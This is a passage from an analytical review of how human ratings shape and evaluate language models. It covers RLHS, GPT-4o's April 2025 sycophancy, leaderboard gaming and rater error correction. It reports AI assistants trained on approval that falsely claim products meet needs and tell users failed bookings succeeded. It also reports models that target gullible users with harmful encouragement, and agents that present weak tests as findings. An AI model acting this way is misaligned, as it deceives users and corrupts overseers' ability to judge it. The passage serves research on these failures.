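The finding is a reason to doubt that all training on human reactions makes a model more persuasive, but it does not contradict Wen and colleagues' human data. With about 167 people per group, the study could have missed an effect of up to roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The topics were matters of opinion, so there were no gold labels from which to calculate a false positive rate. The difference in training methods may also matter. Dalmiere and colleagues' model learned from a fixed set of argument pairs, whereas Wen and colleagues' policies produced new answers throughout training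 and were scored on each, so they could find tricks that no example contained. Dalmiere and colleagues also describe a much larger study, with 76,977 participants and 19 language models, in which training after the initial stage and careful prompting increased political persuasion far more than model size did. One of its methods generated several candidate messages and used a trained model to pick the most persuasive.

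Chandna and colleagues consider it established in theory that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they think this is already visible in products trained on users' own ratings. They question how much the incentive affects a model's behaviour when it is trained on the judgements of hired raters and both the model and the raters have the information they need.

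## What happens when people rate an answer before its consequences are known?

In the experiments on reading passages and programs, a right answer existed when the raters judged, even if they failed to find it. With advice, as in the earlier mortgage example, the outcome often hasn't happened yet, so the rating can only reflect what the user expects. A system trained on such ratings can raise them by giving better advice or by making people more optimistic about the advice it already gives.

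In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that show the second possibility. In one test, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale had it. Only the assistant could see the specifications. An assistant trained on ratings given straight after the conversation replied that two of the three had 8K.

Suppose a suitable purchase is worth 1 to a customer, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. Nothing in the shop is suitable, but the assistant falsely claims that one product is. A customer who is 90% sure that the claim is true expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from buying the product, but gets −1. If the assistant honestly says that nothing is suitable, the customer expects 0 and gets 0. If ratings follow expectations, the false claim gets the higher rating, so training favours it.

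This is similar to the robot hand hovering in front of the camera, except that the customer acts on the false belief and buys the television, while the rater who misjudged the hand only gave a wrong rating. The assistant's words therefore make the outcome worse as well as making the rating less accurate.

### Showing the outcome before the rating

Liang and colleagues show raters a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a user talks to the assistant and makes a decision. A world model, which predicts what happens next, then generates the likely outcome, and the rater sees it before judging the conversation. Waiting for the real outcome would be slow, and would mean letting bad advice harm real people in order to collect data.

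The argument for this rests on a comparison of two quantities. Write $z$ for the user's state of mind after the conversation and $s$ for the state of the world, such as which televisions have 8K. Let $EU(s, z)$ be the benefit we would expect if the world is in state $s$ and the user acts on $z$. A rating given at once reflects the foresight value:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbf{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

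Here $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is what the user believes about the world, which depends on what the assistant said. A rating given after the simulated outcome reflects the hindsight value:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbf{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

Now $s$ comes from the world model's distribution $P^W$. The conversation still affects the result through $z$ because it influences what the user decides to do, as advice should. But if the world model doesn't receive the conversation as input, the assistant can't change the model's prediction for a given $z$ by describing a product more favourably.

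Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about how far ahead the rater needs to see. Suppose that later rewards count for less, by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, and that the rater sees $N$ steps of consequences and chooses according to the usual sigmoid formula. If $\Delta R$ is the true long-run difference between two options, the chance of preferring the first lies between the two values of

$$\sigma\left(\beta\left(\Delta R \pm \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}\right)\right)$$

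The fraction is the most that rewards the rater hasn't seen could change the discounted total. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, it is 9 when $N = 0$, about 3.1 when $N = 10$ and about 0.05 when $N = 50$. A rater who sees enough future steps therefore chooses almost as if they had seen all of them.

The theorem is weaker support for RLHS than it may seem. It assumes that people who rate an answer immediately ignore the future, but the problem was that the assistant had persuaded them to be too optimistic about it. The theorem also doesn't account for a simulator that gets the outcome wrong. The case for simulated outcomes rests on the two definitions above and on the experiments.

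### Happier customers with worse purchases

Liang and colleagues built three advice tasks: shopping, restaurant recommendations and online courses. In each, the assistant sees three options, each with a price and eight features, such as screen resolution or whether a restaurant makes its own pasta. Some features are unspecified, so an honest assistant sometimes has to say it doesn't know. The customer has one requirement and may also want the cheapest option that meets it.

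The assistants were two small open models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. A larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, played the customer, the rater and the world model. The customer visited two shops and picked the one with the better service, and the researchers collected 10,000 such choices per task for training. In one condition, the customer chose right after the conversations. With "partial hindsight", the customer first learned whether the product they had bought met the requirement, and with "oracle hindsight" they got full information.

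The researchers measured real benefit separately. A purchase that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, and no purchase scored 0. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowered the score. The table shows the shopping results for Llama 2, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training method and feedback | Satisfaction | Real benefit | Gap |
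|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 | 1.46 |
| Direct preference optimisation, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Reinforcement learning, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 1.68 |
| Reinforcement learning, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but would have done better to buy nothing. Their satisfaction rose and their real benefit fell as training went on, whereas both rose with partial hindsight. A real benefit of 0.18 is modest, although the best possible average is below 1 because some shops have nothing suitable to sell. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

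The effect also spread a little beyond shopping. After training on the shopping task alone, Llama 3's accuracy at recognising made-up answers fell from 57% to 50% with immediate feedback and was 58% with hindsight feedback. The differences are small, but a developer who trains a model on immediate ratings for one product might reasonably worry about its honesty in other uses.

### Real people in the simulated shop

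After experiments in which language models played every customer, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and gave each of them one of ten shopping scenarios. Half dealt with an assistant trained on immediate feedback and half with one trained on partial hindsight. Participants asked about the feature they needed or about the price, received a pre-generated answer, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

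| | Immediate-feedback assistant | Hindsight-trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The most important result, in the first row, is that people rated the two assistants almost the same before they knew the outcome. A company comparing the assistants on those ratings would have found no reason to prefer either. The early ratings correlated significantly with real benefit only among users of the second assistant, presumably because an honest answer gives people something accurate to base a rating on.

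The study is limited because participants spent about five minutes on a purchase that cost them nothing, and a language model gave the feedback that trained both assistants. It therefore shows that the trained assistants affect real people differently, but not that human raters would give good feedback after seeing a simulated outcome. The researchers also compared the simulated customer's choices with people's in ten scenarios, with 30 participants each. The majority's preferred shop matched the model's choice every time, which is encouraging, but ten scenarios is a small sample.

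### What depends on the simulator?

RLHS tolerates some mistakes by the simulator. In the example of the shop without an 8K television, if the simulator wrongly reports a suitable purchase with probability $e$, whatever the assistant said, the false claim earns $e - (1 - e) = 2e - 1$ on average and the honest answer earns 0. The honest answer therefore earns more on average as long as the simulator is right more than half the time. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own, much weaker model, real benefit with reinforcement learning fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

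This tolerance depends on the simulator not seeing the conversation. If the simulator reads the assistant's false claim that a television is 8K and treats it as true, the simulated customer opens the box and finds an 8K television, and the false claim is rewarded again.

Keeping them apart does not solve everything, because an assistant also influences which option the customer picks. Suppose the simulator overestimates how quickly graduates of one kind of course find jobs. Nothing the assistant says can cause this error, but training will still reward it for steering people towards those courses. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulated outcomes. That is true of what it says about an option, but the assistant can still gain reward by favouring options that the simulator overrates.

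The experiments hardly test this problem, because a table of features determined whether a purchase was suitable, which left little to predict. For a mortgage or a medical decision, a developer would need a simulator that gets the consequences roughly right, and could also use it to improve the advice directly. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

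Partial hindsight also misses anything the customer never finds out. In one failure the researchers report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained assistant mentioned only the $950 one and called it the only option that met the requirement. The rating came after the customer had bought it and got the racks, but the customer still didn't know about the cheaper one and so had no reason to complain.

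### Users and hired raters

RLHS imitates users, whose feedback differs from that of hired raters. Developers like user feedback partly because it is free. Users also know things that a hired rater has to guess, such as what they meant by the question and what they can afford. But they often ask because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to check it. A hired rater may have instructions, allotted time and tools for looking things up.

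Paid raters and users also have different incentives. Wen and colleagues paid their raters more for correct verdicts, and most employers at least dismiss careless raters. Nobody pays users to be accurate, and a user may press thumbs-up because an answer relieved them or agreed with them.

Users usually rate advice before they know how it turned out, because the thumbs-up button is next to the answer and few people return to an old conversation to report what happened. If they rated the advice after seeing the results, they would be better judges of it than hired raters, who almost never live with the consequences.

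Hired raters and users also differ in how much a model can find out about them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model usually has no information about the hired rater who will score its answer, so training can only find tricks that work on raters in general. When users rate the answers, the model has their messages in the conversation, so training can teach it to treat people differently according to what they will reward.

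### A model that singles out two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues tested this with simulated users. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly updated it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model that played the users. In the four settings, users asked a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, booked a trip, asked whether to try something risky, or raised a political topic.

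The booking setting is the most similar to the shopping assistant. The model tries to make a booking with a software tool, and the tool returns an error. The user can't see any of this. Users tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A real traveller would discover the lie at the airport, long after rating the answer.

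In the therapy setting, the model learned to encourage users' harmful urges because the simulated users rewarded encouragement. It is unrealistic for every user to do this, so the researchers also ran versions in which most users rewarded sensible advice. Even when harmful answers could win approval from only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of those users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to spot, but the researchers report that the result did not depend on this wording.

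Mixing ordinary safety training into each round did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway. With 2% gameable users, the trained model scored about the same as the original, because the tests contained nothing that would trigger the behaviour.

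The second safeguard used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions of the filter was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but made it try more often to discourage the trip, which is harder to recognise as harmful. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through.

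When Williams and colleagues let the therapy model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. The model may not have arrived at the advice that way, but its written reasoning could easily reassure someone checking it for bad intentions.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful answers. The study shows that training will find such users if they exist, but not how many exist. The booking result depends less on those instructions, because even a sensible user in that setting cannot see that the booking failed. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, because repeatedly releasing such models would be expensive and ethically difficult. A few months later, an update to ChatGPT accidentally provided some evidence about real users.

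### ChatGPT's update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had supported delusions.

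OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, explained that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, and also changed how the model used its memory of users and more recent data.

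Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with and without those ratings, so we can't tell how much of the shift they caused.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

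OpenAI released the model despite its testers' unease because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a weak check on the training because it relied partly on the same kind of quick approval that the new reward signal had encouraged, so a model that had learned to win thumbs-ups would be expected to do well on it.

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started the full rollback, which took about a day. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future releases even when the A/B results look good.

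The episode supports the worry about quick ratings, but it differs from the shopping case because flattery is visible in the answer itself. Many users evidently recognised the problem once they had used the model for a few days or seen other people's conversations, and their complaints were more informative than the average thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. Users would share fewer screenshots of a false claim about a television, or of a harmful suggestion made to one user in fifty.

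### Failures that users don't react to

Users often don't object when something goes wrong, which limits what developers can learn from complaints. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024 and judged that 63% contained some kind of failure. In 79% of those failed conversations, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. In 12% the user visibly reacted, and the remaining 9% contained both failures that the user reacted to and failures that the user didn't.

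The 79% may overstate how often users missed a failure, because 63% of all the conversations consisted of a single question and answer. A user who noticed a bad answer and closed the window would count as not reacting. In conversations with more than one exchange, users did not react to 50% of failures, which is probably a fairer estimate of how often people let a failure pass when they had a chance to object.

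The labels are also uncertain, since language models assigned them. Two models agreed on 94% of the labels when both worked from the same summary of the conversation, and on 86% when each read the conversation itself. As with human raters, agreement doesn't show that the labels are right.

Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single questions to four newer models, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but the design made this almost inevitable, because no user saw the new answers or could react to them.

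In their comparison of subjects, visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where users can run the code and often know the field. In creative writing, the typical failure was a plausible answer to something slightly different from what the user had asked for. Complaints therefore give developers a sample of failures skewed towards those that users can easily check.

### What people rated highly and what they regretted

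A thumbs-up is a clearer sign of approval than silence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by the company. The ratings came from conversations that could leave people worse off. They call this "disempowerment potential" and divide it into three kinds. The chatbot may distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming that the neighbours are spying on them. It may make moral judgements for the user, such as declaring a partner toxic. Or it may take over personal decisions, for example by writing all of the user's romantic messages.

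Serious cases are rare. The most common was severe potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. But rates were much higher in some areas, and about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind.

The ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The pattern was similar across subjects, so more generous ratings from people who discuss relationships don't fully explain it.

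The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had happened. Some users came to believe a conspiracy theory that the chatbot had endorsed, and acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Their conversations still had above-average ratings, and most of these users showed no regret. Others sent messages that the chatbot had written for them and came back upset, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Ratings for these conversations were well below average.

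Ratings seem to have depended on what users had noticed by the time they rated. People who had discovered the damage rated the conversation poorly, while those who still held the false belief were pleased with it. The method partly explains the low ratings, since the researchers used expressions of regret to identify harmful actions, and someone who has just written that they regret something is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The high ratings from people who had adopted false beliefs are therefore more informative.

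These data can't show whether people changed their minds, because each rating applies to a whole conversation and the researchers could not follow users from one conversation to the next. Someone who regretted the advice a month later but never told Claude still counts as satisfied. The raters are also volunteers, and a language model did the classifying. Its labels were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

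It is also unclear whether the higher ratings are mistakes. "Potential" includes conversations that turned out well, and a shy person may be right to be grateful for a well-written message. Users who already like and trust the chatbot may also delegate more to it and rate it more highly. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show similar users different answers and ask them to rate the answers again later.

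Ratings like these do harm through training only if they reach the model, and developers can dilute or correct them first. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the best. Selecting from more answers changed the rate of disempowering replies little, so the preference model neither favoured such replies, as users apparently did, nor selected against them.

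## Can human ratings show whether a model has improved?

Before releasing a new version of a model, developers usually ask people to compare it with the old one or to judge a sample of its answers. OpenAI did this with its April 2025 update to ChatGPT, and released the update partly because users reacted positively.

Human evaluation catches some failures of training. Wen and colleagues point out that a policy does limited harm if it merely exploits a flawed reward model, because people can recognise and reject its bad outputs. This safeguard fails when evaluators make the same mistakes as the people whose judgements trained the model, as they would if they watched the hovering robot hand through the same camera. Approval can therefore rise because the model's work is better or because its errors are more convincing.

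Developers who spot-check outputs themselves can be misled in the same way. An engineer who reads 40 answers before a release may know a lot about language models but can't verify a medical answer any better than a hired rater given the same few minutes.

### Approval, accuracy and error rates

Write $a$ for the model's accuracy, $t$ for the share of right outputs that raters accept, and $f$ for their false positive rate. The approval rate $A$ combines the right outputs that raters accept and the wrong ones that they accept by mistake:

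$$A = t\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

Raters can approve more of a model's answers even when the model has not become more accurate. Suppose half of its answers are right, and raters accept 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. They then approve 0.35 + 0.20 = 55% of all answers. Now suppose training makes the wrong answers more convincing and changes nothing else, so that raters accept 65% of them. (Wen and colleagues measured a similar increase in one of their reading experiments.) Approval rises to 0.35 + 0.325 = 67.5%, and an engineer who reads 40 answers would typically approve 27 instead of 22. The chance that an approved answer is right falls from 64% to 52%.

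If we know the error rates, we can solve the equation for accuracy:

$$a = \frac{A - f}{t - f}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it when an AI model does the judging. The algebra is the same for human raters. But if the developer applies error rates measured before training to the new model, the corrected accuracy is (0.675 − 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.4), or about 92%. A model that had not improved would seem to have nearly doubled its accuracy. The correction would be more misleading than the raw approval rate, which rose by only 12.5 points.

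*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states the assumption behind reusing error rates for another model, which is that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. Training on approval is likely to break this assumption, because it favours whatever raters wrongly accept. An approval rate of 67.5% fits very different accuracies, depending on the new false positive rate:

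| False positive rate after training | Accuracy implied by 67.5% approval |
|---|---|
| 40% | 92% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 65% | 50% |

The developer therefore has to measure the error rates again on the new model's outputs. Even then, the correction may not help much. At a false positive rate of 65%, raters accept right answers only 5 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so an error of one point in the approval rate shifts the estimated accuracy by 20 points. With a sample of 400 verdicts, the approval rate has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and the corrected accuracy estimate has one of about 47 points.

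*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an AI judge reported no defects in a batch of an AI agent's work, but human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction can't recover any of these defects, because it scales up the judge's reports and there were none.

### What leaderboard voters can check

The best-known public evaluations by human raters are preference leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It scores the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes.

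Hiding the models' names prevents people from favouring a famous brand. Voters also know what they meant by the prompt, and they can run code or open a link. But nothing requires them to check an answer, and most apparently decide quickly. *MedArena* (2026), a similar platform for clinicians, reports that its users spend a median of 55 seconds on a pair of answers, while LMArena users typically spend a few seconds.

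Organisers can remove careless votes more easily than mistaken ones, because a voter who reads both answers carefully can still believe a false claim. *RSI Arena* (2026) counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, which left 1,291 of 1,685 votes in its first round. In a later round, voters passed 161 of 167 attention checks.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied votes on AI systems that search the web and cite sources. A language model compared about 800 conversations with the cited pages and sorted the citations by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or were irrelevant. Answers with more supporting citations won more votes, but so did answers with more irrelevant ones (Bradley-Terry coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect. These are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations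 may have had other merits. Still, if voters had routinely opened the links, we would expect irrelevant citations to help much less than supporting ones.

The votes aren't random, however. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) notes that the original Chatbot Arena paper found agreement between votes and expert judgement. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 pairs. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. *SciArena* (2025) describes a platform where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature. The platform's own team reviewed 133 votes and considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong. These reviews show that informed people often find the votes sensible, but not that the winning answers were correct, since a reviewer can overlook the same error as the voter.

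### What style control removes

Leaderboard organisers know that presentation affects votes, and some adjust for it. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a method called style control. They added differences in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists to the formula that predicts the winner:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k\, z_k\Big)$$

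Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the two models' scores, $z_k$ is the difference between the answers in feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, the formula attributes those wins to length, and the models' scores reflect the remaining differences in votes. Length had the largest effect. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

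Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give correctness as an example of the "substance" they want to isolate, but style control doesn't measure correctness. It adjusts for listed features such as length and formatting, and everything else stays in the model's score. If a model wins votes with an invented quotation, and its answer isn't longer or more heavily formatted than its rival's, those votes count as substance. Style control may also remove real quality from the score, because a longer answer can be better when it is more complete.

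Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested whether adjusting for formatting, length and language brings a ranking closer to models' ability. They used about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were most consistently linked with winning. The adjustments moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On the live site, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

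Zilinskas and colleagues then compared the rankings with seven capability tests that don't depend on votes. The broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, covered 38 of the models. Its correlation was 0.72 with the raw ranking, 0.70 with the ranking adjusted for formatting, and 0.64 with the fully adjusted ranking. The formatting adjustment gave a slightly lower correlation on all seven tests, so there was no sign that it made the ranking better, but the differences were too uncertain to show that it made the ranking worse.

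A correlation of 0.72 suggests that votes can separate much stronger models from much weaker ones. But developers usually want to compare two similar versions, and the ranks of GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium show how much a single model's position can depend on the treatment of style.

### Do people vote for the more accurate answer?

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' votes with their own ratings of the same answers. The clinicians picked the better of two anonymous answers to a medical question and scored each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harm. In about 5,200 comparisons with these scores, they chose the answer they rated less accurate only 2.1% of the time, and the one they rated more harmful 4.0% of the time. But they rated the chosen answer no more accurate than the other in 39% of the comparisons, and no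 safer in 46%.

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety, but their results also allow a milder interpretation. Most of the 39% were ties in accuracy, so something else had to decide the vote. When the accuracy scores differed, the clinicians chose the more accurate answer about 97% of the time. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, though completeness is arguably part of a good medical answer. The study also can't detect errors that the clinicians missed, because a missed error would affect both the vote and the score.

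Even if voters care about accuracy, a model that presents its answers better can beat an equally accurate one, because often both answers are right or both are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, independently of each other. Both will be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so accuracy can't decide the vote on 68% of them. Suppose the new model wins 60% of those votes because its writing is more polished, and voters pick the right answer 75% of the time on the other questions. The new model will then win about 57% of all votes, which is a lead of nearly 50 points on the scale that leaderboards commonly use. Voters may have good reason to prefer the better-written of two correct answers, but this lead doesn't show that the new model makes fewer mistakes. As models become more accurate, both answers are right more often, so presentation decides a larger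 share of the votes.

### Votes as a target and a moving standard

A leaderboard becomes less informative when developers optimise for it. LMArena says that users' preferences have changed how developers train models and which ones they release. Developers can also train reward models on votes from the site, and Wen and colleagues used one such reward model in their experiments. A model trained with one is then ranked by the same kind of votes it was trained to win, so its rank has the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B test before the ChatGPT update.

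In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena described this version as customised "to optimize for human preference". It said that Meta should have made this clearer, and changed its rules.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena, found that some companies could test several variants of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, according to the audit (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison). This selection alone can inflate a score. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest will on average be about 20 points too high.

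Raters' standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Among 14 pairs that often appeared in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, although the researchers could identify them only by network address. The log doesn't contain the prompts, so harder questions may explain part of the rise, but it persisted when the researchers controlled for the recorded features of the prompts.

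This drift can hide progress from anyone who looks only at how often people are dissatisfied. Going by the votes, a typical model from August 2024 would beat one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

The stronger model's share of decisive votes did not drift in 2024, so a developer can compare versions side by side or keep some old models in the test as a fixed reference. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models to correct for the drift, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19. A fixed reference corrects for a change in standards that affects all models, but not for errors that have become more convincing only in the new model.

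### Withheld answers and later outcomes

A developer can find out whether a model's errors have become more convincing by including questions with known answers in the raters' work and withholding the answers. Wen and colleagues did this, as did the studies with planted errors. The developer then calculates the new model's accuracy and the raters' new error rates from the same verdicts. To measure a false positive rate of 65% to within about 5 points, the developer needs around 350 wrong outputs.

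For questions with gold labels, the developer can measure accuracy directly and does not need the ratings. Raters' error rates on these questions help interpret ratings on other questions, but this assumes that raters make similar mistakes on both. That assumption may be too optimistic, since questions with known answers are often easier to check.

A safer approach is to draw a random sample of the new model's ordinary outputs and have experts check them thoroughly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method called PPI++ that combines such a sample with cheap ratings of everything else:

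$$\hat a = \bar Y + \lambda\,(A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the accuracy of the checked sample, and the bracket is raters' approval rate for all outputs minus their approval rate for the sample. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how informative the ratings are. In the earlier example, the best weight is about 0.3 with the error rates from before training and about 0.06 with those from after training. At the lower weight, the ratings add almost nothing to what the experts found.

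This works only if experts can establish the truth, and for advice about the future, the developer has to wait for the outcome. A sound test would randomly assign users to the old or new model, ask for a rating straight away, and find out later what happened. How a mortgage customer fares depends mostly on things the chatbot doesn't control, such as interest rates, but random assignment means these affect both groups equally. The shopping study by Liang and colleagues collected ratings before and after the outcome, though only for pretend purchases.

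Follow-ups are slow, and people who reply months later may differ from those who don't. By the time the results arrive, the developer may have replaced the model. The data can still show which kinds of early ratings predicted good outcomes, but the developer would need to check that they also do so for later models.

### Judges who have already worked on the question

Some work, such as a research paper, has neither an answer key nor an outcome that arrives soon enough. Some developers have tested AI-written papers by submitting them to conferences for blind review. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that this is a weak test. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted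 papers. Reviewers may not be experts on a paper's question, and NeurIPS doesn't expect them to verify every line. A developer can also generate many papers with little effort, submit them and report only the successes.

Kirgis and colleagues instead used judges with private knowledge, in what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. An AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model credit and additional computing power for experiments. It could search the web, but the researchers' results were not there. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. They had spent months on the question, so they knew which approaches were promising and what a serious attempt involved.

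They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, and had come up with hypotheses similar to the researchers' own early ideas. But they dropped the hypotheses after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. One agent was looking for a way to detect when a model's data had changed. It tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed there. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". A reviewer new to the topic might also have objected, but Nguyen could better judge how much the agent had left untried.

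The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which disagreed with each other. The most lenient recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight in their final reports. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the tool can recognise good research, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected these two papers.

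This caution applies to some extent to the human judges too, since the experiment contained no good AI-written paper for them to accept. They knew an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach to the question, and were coauthors of the evaluation. A stronger design would include another research team's attempt at the same question and conceal who wrote each paper, though this would be expensive. The rejections are still fairly convincing, because the reviewers gave specific reasons and were confident in their scores. A run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the questions had similar problems. Two questions are far too few to estimate how often agents succeed. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

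Private knowledge is useful on a smaller scale too. An accountant can ask a chatbot about a case they have already settled, and a historian can ask about letters that only they have read. These raters can still be wrong, especially if the model finds something they missed, but they depend less on how convincing the answer sounds.

### When the rating is the outcome

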